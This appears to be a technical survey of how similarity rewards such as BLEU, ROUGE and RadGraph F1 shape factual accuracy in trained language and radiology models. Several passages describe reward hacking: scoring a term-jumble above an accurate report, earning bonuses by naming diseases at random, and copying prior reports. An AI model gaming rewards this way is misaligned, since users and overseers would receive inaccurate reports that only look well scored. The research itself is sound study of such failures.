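A similarity reward contains no check for truth. It reliably favors true statements only when the reference is correct, the policy can know or see what the reference describes, and false alternatives resemble the reference less than true ones do. Suppose a policy can write a true or a false version of some claim. The reference contains the true version with probability *c* and otherwise the same false one, and agreeing with the reference on this point is worth *m*. The false version also gains *w* if the rest of its wording is closer to the reference. On average,

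$$R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{false}} = (2c-1)\,m - w.$$

In the clinical trial example, the reference is correct, so *c* is 1. Under token F1, dropping "not" lowers the score by 0.05, which is *m*. The wording of the faithful paraphrase "The trial showed no benefit in patients over 65" lowers its score by 0.40, which is *w*. The difference is −0.35, so the false near-copy scores higher than the faithful paraphrase.

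The formula assumes the policy can tell the two versions apart. If it can't, training pushes it toward whichever version appears more often in the references for similar prompts.

### Factual accuracy after training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues tested the accuracy of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: one trained with supervised fine-tuning, one with a reward model and one with BLEU. The models answered 200 questions from FreshQA, which need only short answers, and 100 questions each from LongFact and AskHistorians, which need long ones. VeriScore, a scoring system, then extracted the verifiable claims from each answer, searched Google for each claim, and used a language model to judge whether the top ten results supported it. A claim counts as unsupported if the results contradict it or are inconclusive.

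If an answer makes *N* claims and the search supports *S* of them, its score is

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

*K* is a typical number of claims for the dataset: 4 for FreshQA, 32 for LongFact and 21 for AskHistorians.

| Dataset | Training | Claims per answer | Precision | Recall | F1@*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Supervised | 4.2 | 57.2 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
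| | Reward model | 9.2 | 56.0 | 73.6 | 60.7 |
| | BLEU | 6.7 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | Supervised | 42.4 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| | Reward model | 43.6 | 81.6 | 93.8 | 87.0 |
| | BLEU | 49.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | Supervised | 28.8 | 48.4 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| | Reward model | 29.6 | 45.0 | 61.2 | 50.5 |
| | BLEU | 30.1 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 54.2 |

The BLEU version scored highest on LongFact and AskHistorians and practically tied with the reward-model version on FreshQA. It had the highest precision on all three datasets. On FreshQA, the reward-model version made up for its lower precision by making more claims, which raised its recall.

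The BLEU version scores 2.0 points higher than the next-best model on LongFact and 2.8 points higher on AskHistorians. Each result comes from a single run on 100 questions, without an error range, so the leads could be partly due to chance. Chang and colleagues also tested only one supervised model for accuracy, leaving out a longer supervised run that did better on their general benchmarks and might have narrowed the gap.

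BLEU is unlikely to have taught the model these particular facts, since most of the training prompts were writing tasks. It may instead have taught the model a habit of inventing fewer details, because BLEU encourages invention less than supervised fine-tuning does, as long as most references are correct. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question. One FreshQA question asks how old the world's oldest verified living person is. The BLEU version named Kane Tanaka, who had died in April 2022. It gave a wrong birth date and no age, and said Tanaka had lived through both world wars and seen many technological advances. VeriScore extracted 19 claims, including two versions of the claim that Tanaka lived through the First World War, and accepted at least 13, which gives a score of at least 0.81 by the formula. The supervised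 version gave an age, 120, but only three of its seven claims had support, so it scores 0.55.

The verifier also contradicted itself on the BLEU version's answer, accepting that Tanaka was the oldest living person but rejecting that she was still alive in October 2023. A higher VeriScore therefore doesn't prove that answers are more correct. BLEU training doesn't always produce evasive answers. When asked how many Chinese paddlefish remain in the wild, the BLEU version gave the most direct answer of the three, that there are none left.

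### What wrong references teach

When *c* falls below 0.5, the reward favors the error, even if the average of *c* across the dataset is high. Suppose 95% of the references are correct and the other 5% repeat the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The policy can recognize questions about the Great Wall, and for those questions *c* is 0. If one output in a group corrects the misconception and the others repeat it in similar words, a GRPO step makes the correction less likely.

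Scattered errors do less damage. If a few references give wrong years for different events, the policy cannot predict which year will be wrong or what will replace it. The correct year still matches most often, and the errors mainly add noise.

References can also go out of date. A reference that named Tanaka as the oldest living person was correct until April 2022 and has rewarded a false answer since then.

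Li and colleagues saw ratings drop when they used Reddit answers as references, which fits this account. But the ratings measured general quality, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop came from false statements.

### Objects that are not in the picture

A correct reference can still teach a model to make things up if it contains details the model can't detect. Image captioning is an early example. Researchers commonly trained captioning models to reproduce captions written by people, then trained them further with an overlap reward called CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. This second stage used self-critical training, which compares a sampled caption with the model's most probable one, much as Paulus and colleagues did for summaries.

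*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) found that self-critical training raised CIDEr scores but also made the models mention more objects that weren't in the image. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 13.1% of the objects mentioned were absent. Models with similar scores on the usual caption metrics could differ considerably in how many objects they invented. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) found that higher caption scores also came with more invented objects in several later models.

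Rewarding similarity to a reference can teach a model to mention objects that aren't in the image. Kitchens usually have sinks, so a model that recognizes a kitchen but can't make out the details will often match a reference by mentioning a sink. If there is no sink, the mention lowers the score no more than naming a real dog that no annotator mentioned, because both are unmatched words. CIDEr also gives rarer words more weight, so correctly guessing a specific object raises the score more than matching another "the".

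A captioning model has less incentive to guess when it can better recognize what is in the image. The 2018 study found that models whose captions were more consistent with the image often invented fewer objects. The 2021 study reduced invented objects by giving models a list of detected objects as additional input. For one model, the list also raised ordinary caption scores, as one would expect if the model could now match more references without guessing.

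### Earlier scans the model never received

In chest X-ray reports, radiologists compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones and write that a finding is "new" or "unchanged". A model that receives only the new scan lacks the information to make this comparison.

Suppose 60% of the references for a certain kind of scan read "There is a small left pleural effusion, unchanged from the prior study", and the other 40% stop after "effusion" (fluid around the lung). A policy that always adds the phrase about the prior study gets an average token F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for one that always leaves it out. Training therefore favors the phrase, although 40% of the references mention no earlier scan and the policy has no evidence for the statement even when it is right.

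Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, measured how often this happens after supervised fine-tuning. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B on single images and another with extra information, including earlier studies where available. They tested both without the extra information and counted the reports that contained any of 33 words and phrases, such as "stable", "worsened" and "compared to".

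| Section of report | Trained on the image alone | Trained with earlier studies and other context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (summary and diagnosis) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second version was trained on many of these comparisons together with the studies they referred to, so it could learn to make them mainly when it had something to compare. It still sometimes made them when it had nothing to compare. The count probably includes some false alarms, since a phrase like "increased lung markings" can describe a single scan. Kang and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their figures reflect only what the models learned from the references. The arithmetic above suggests that an overlap reward would make the problem worse wherever such phrases are common.

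Another solution is to remove the comparisons from the references. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used GPT-4 to mark each line of a report as containing no comparison, only a comparison, or a mixture, and to rewrite the mixed lines to describe only the current scan. The prompt included examples for 37 common terms, which the researchers prepared with radiologists. One term was "stable", as in "Heart size and mediastinum are stable". The cleaning takes some medical judgment, because deleting such a sentence also deletes the observation that nothing alarming has happened to the heart.

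Giving the model the patient's previous report creates a different shortcut, because the model can copy it. When little has changed, the old report is already close to the new reference, so a policy that copied it would earn most of the available reward but miss the changes a doctor needs to know about. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several models with a baseline that copied the previous report. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma barely beat this baseline. The team's own model clearly outperformed it, including on reports where the disease had progressed.

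### Rewards for clinical findings

In radiology, too, a false report can be worded almost the same as a true one. "No pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" differ by one word, but only the second describes a collapsed lung. Researchers have therefore built rewards based on the medical content of reports. Labeling programs such as CheXpert and CheXbert read a report and mark which of 14 categories, such as pneumonia or fracture, it describes as present. Comparing the labels for the output with those for the reference gives an F1 score for findings. RadGraph F1 instead compares the clinical terms in the two reports and the relations between them.

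Two studies disagree about whether such rewards work better than BLEU. Guo, Tahir and Wang (*REVA-PO*, 2026) and Lu, Yuan and colleagues (*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, 2026) both trained Qwen2.5-VL models on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays and reports from a single hospital. Guo and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model and CheXpert labels, while Lu and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter model and CheXbert labels, so scores can be compared only within each study.

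| Study | Reward | Precision of findings | Recall of findings | Findings F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None (supervised) | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 | 0.118 |
| | RadGraph F1 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.123 |
| | BLEU-4 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 | 0.143 |
| Lu and colleagues | None (supervised) | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| | Findings F1 | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
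| | Findings F1 plus BLEU-2 | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| | Findings F1, then both | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, rewarding BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, improved the findings more than rewarding RadGraph F1, a medical measure that turned out to be easy to exploit. In one example, RadGraph F1 gave a coherent and accurate report 0.50 but gave a jumble beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" 0.75, because the jumble contained more of the right terms. BLEU gave the report 0.167 and the jumble only 0.029, because the jumble broke up most of the reference's word sequences.

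Guo and colleagues also checked how often BLEU and CheXpert F1 would push training in the same direction. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and computed each report's advantage under both measures. Before reinforcement learning, the two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of reports, and the same report scored highest on both measures for 61.9% of X-rays. So BLEU usually, but not always, favored reports with more accurate findings.

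Other parts of the training setup in this study contributed to the results with BLEU. A separate classifier added likely findings to the prompt, so the policy didn't depend entirely on its own reading of the image. Every few passes through the data, training also went back to the checkpoint with the best validation score, which included RadGraph F1, so a clinical measure influenced the result even though the reward was pure BLEU. The penalty for drifting from an earlier policy mattered too. When that penalty had the same weight for every output, findings F1 reached only 0.484. Without the penalty, it fell to 0.463, below the supervised model.

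When Guo and colleagues used CheXpert F1 as the reward, training collapsed early every time. They blame the wide spread of CheXpert scores within groups, but GRPO divides by that spread, so the spread can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues used a very similar reward without such a collapse. Their reward raised findings F1 by a third and halved BLEU-4, which is strong evidence that a report can get closer to the reference's diagnosis while moving away from its wording.

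Most of this gain came from recall. The policy learned to report many more findings, while precision rose only from 0.441 to 0.486, so about half of the findings it reported still weren't in the reference. The same measure served as both reward and test, and its 14 categories don't record which side of the chest a finding is on or how large it is, so a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side gets full credit. Lu and colleagues' results suggest this limit too. Training on all the data and on a selected 20% gave the same findings F1, 0.516, but RadGraph F1 was 0.289 with all the data and 0.231 with the 20%.

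Adding BLEU to the findings reward recovered the lost wording with little or no loss of accuracy. Training on findings first and then on both worked best and brought BLEU-4 slightly above the supervised model's. The drop in findings F1 from 0.514 to 0.510 is too small to show the conflict between accuracy and style that Lu and colleagues see when the two rewards are mixed from the start.

They also changed how the advantage applies to individual words. GRPO gives "There is" the same credit as "pneumonia". Their method multiplies the advantage of each token by

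$$1 + \beta s_t,$$

where $s_t$ measures how strongly the token affects CheXbert's labels for the diseases in the reference. On the full dataset this raised findings F1 from 0.507 to 0.516 and BLEU-4 from 0.074 to 0.125. The change addresses the problem that words without facts dominate an overlap score, but it does so by changing the update instead of the reward.

### Counting errors, matching sentences and checking support

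Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a reward from overlap, embedding and clinical measures, plus a language model that counts clinical errors in a report. Training with this reward gave better results on RadCliQ, a composite score for radiology reports, than training with BLEU alone. That comparison is somewhat circular, because they had designed the reward to align with RadCliQ. A more informative run left out only the error counter. Errors per report then fluctuated without consistently improving, whereas with the counter they fell steadily. In this experiment, a mixture of similarity measures, including RadGraph F1, wasn't enough to reduce clinical errors as measured by the counter.

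Four radiologists later rated the finished system's reports above those of GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa and found the fewest errors in them. The ratings support the system as a whole, but they don't show which part of the reward was responsible, because the radiologists didn't rate versions trained on other rewards.

Another approach compares reports sentence by sentence. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, turned each sentence into an embedding and measured how far it was from the nearest sentence in the other report:

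$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j d(\hat{y}_i, y_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i d(\hat{y}_i, y_j)\right), \qquad d = \frac{1-\cos}{2}.$$

The output has *n* sentences $\hat{y}_i$, the reference has *m* sentences $y_j$, and the reward is 1 − *D*. The model can then list findings in any order without losing reward. On average over three models and two datasets, rewards of this kind improved findings F1 by 4.5% and RadGraph F1 by 7.8%.

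Embeddings still handle negation poorly. Suppose a reversed finding has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the original, as the negated polar bear sentence did. Reversing one sentence in a five-sentence report would then lower the reward by only 0.006.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, compared three rewards, which were BLEU, a mix of ROUGE-L and medical terms, and a language model judge. Each improved the model, and all three together worked best. But they scored this comparison by ROUGE-L, which can't show which reward made the reports more accurate. Their reward for medical terms also gives a bonus for words from a fixed list, whether or not the patient has the condition. The bonus is capped, but the policy can earn it up to the cap by mentioning diseases at random.

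In summarization, an entailment reward can serve the same purpose as a clinical one. It uses a model to judge whether one text logically supports another. If that model compares the summary with the source article, mistakes in the reference and details found only there don't affect the reward. But a summarizer can score well by copying a single sentence from the article, so the entailment reward has to be paired with one for covering the important points. Similarity to a reference can be that second reward. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, for example, added an entailment reward to ROUGE.

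### Similarity as a label for truth

Researchers also use similarity to decide which answers are true when they test models. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception, along with true and false reference answers for each question. One of its scoring options counts a model's answer as true if it is more similar to the closest true reference than to the closest false one.

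The false references are an improvement on an ordinary similarity score, since an answer no longer does well just by being on topic. But the method still depends on true and false answers having different wording. Take an invented pair of references, "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" (true) and "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" (false), and use ROUGE-L:

| Answer | Similarity to true reference | Similarity to false reference | Difference | Label |
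|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, cracking your knuckles is harmless | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.08 | False |
| Cracking your knuckles does cause arthritis | 0.92 | 0.73 | +0.20 | True |

Both labels are wrong. Using several references of each kind makes such mistakes less common, because a true answer is more likely to have a close match.

Labeling answers as true or false by their similarity to a reference can also distort research on hallucination detectors, which are meant to identify a model's false answers from signs such as its uncertainty. When testing a detector, many researchers count any answer with a ROUGE-L below 0.3 as false. If the reference is "Mary Shelley", a correct answer that contains the name falls below 0.3 once it reaches twelve words. In the tests in *The Illusion of Progress*, answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

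Three people each checked 200 answers for that study. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labeled false were actually false, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini as a judge. Each method caught 96% of the false answers. The researchers deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

The choice of label changes which detectors look good. One of the simplest uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer was under the model that generated it. On one set of questions answered by a Mistral model, this detector scored 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's, where guessing gives 0.5. The study reports a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; dividing by the higher one gives 31%. The effect also varied by model. With a Llama model, three of the six detectors had higher average scores with the judge's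 labels.

Length accounts for much of the distortion. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content, the detection score on the same questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Length is somewhat informative, since the answers the judge labeled false also tended to be longer. With the judge's labels, the average length of several answers to the same question detected Mistral's false answers slightly better than a more complex method called Eigenscore (0.713 versus 0.694). But ROUGE greatly exaggerates how informative length is, because it labels long answers false even when they are true. A developer who chose a detector using ROUGE's labels and then used it as a reward would teach a policy to be brief, whether or not its answers became more accurate.
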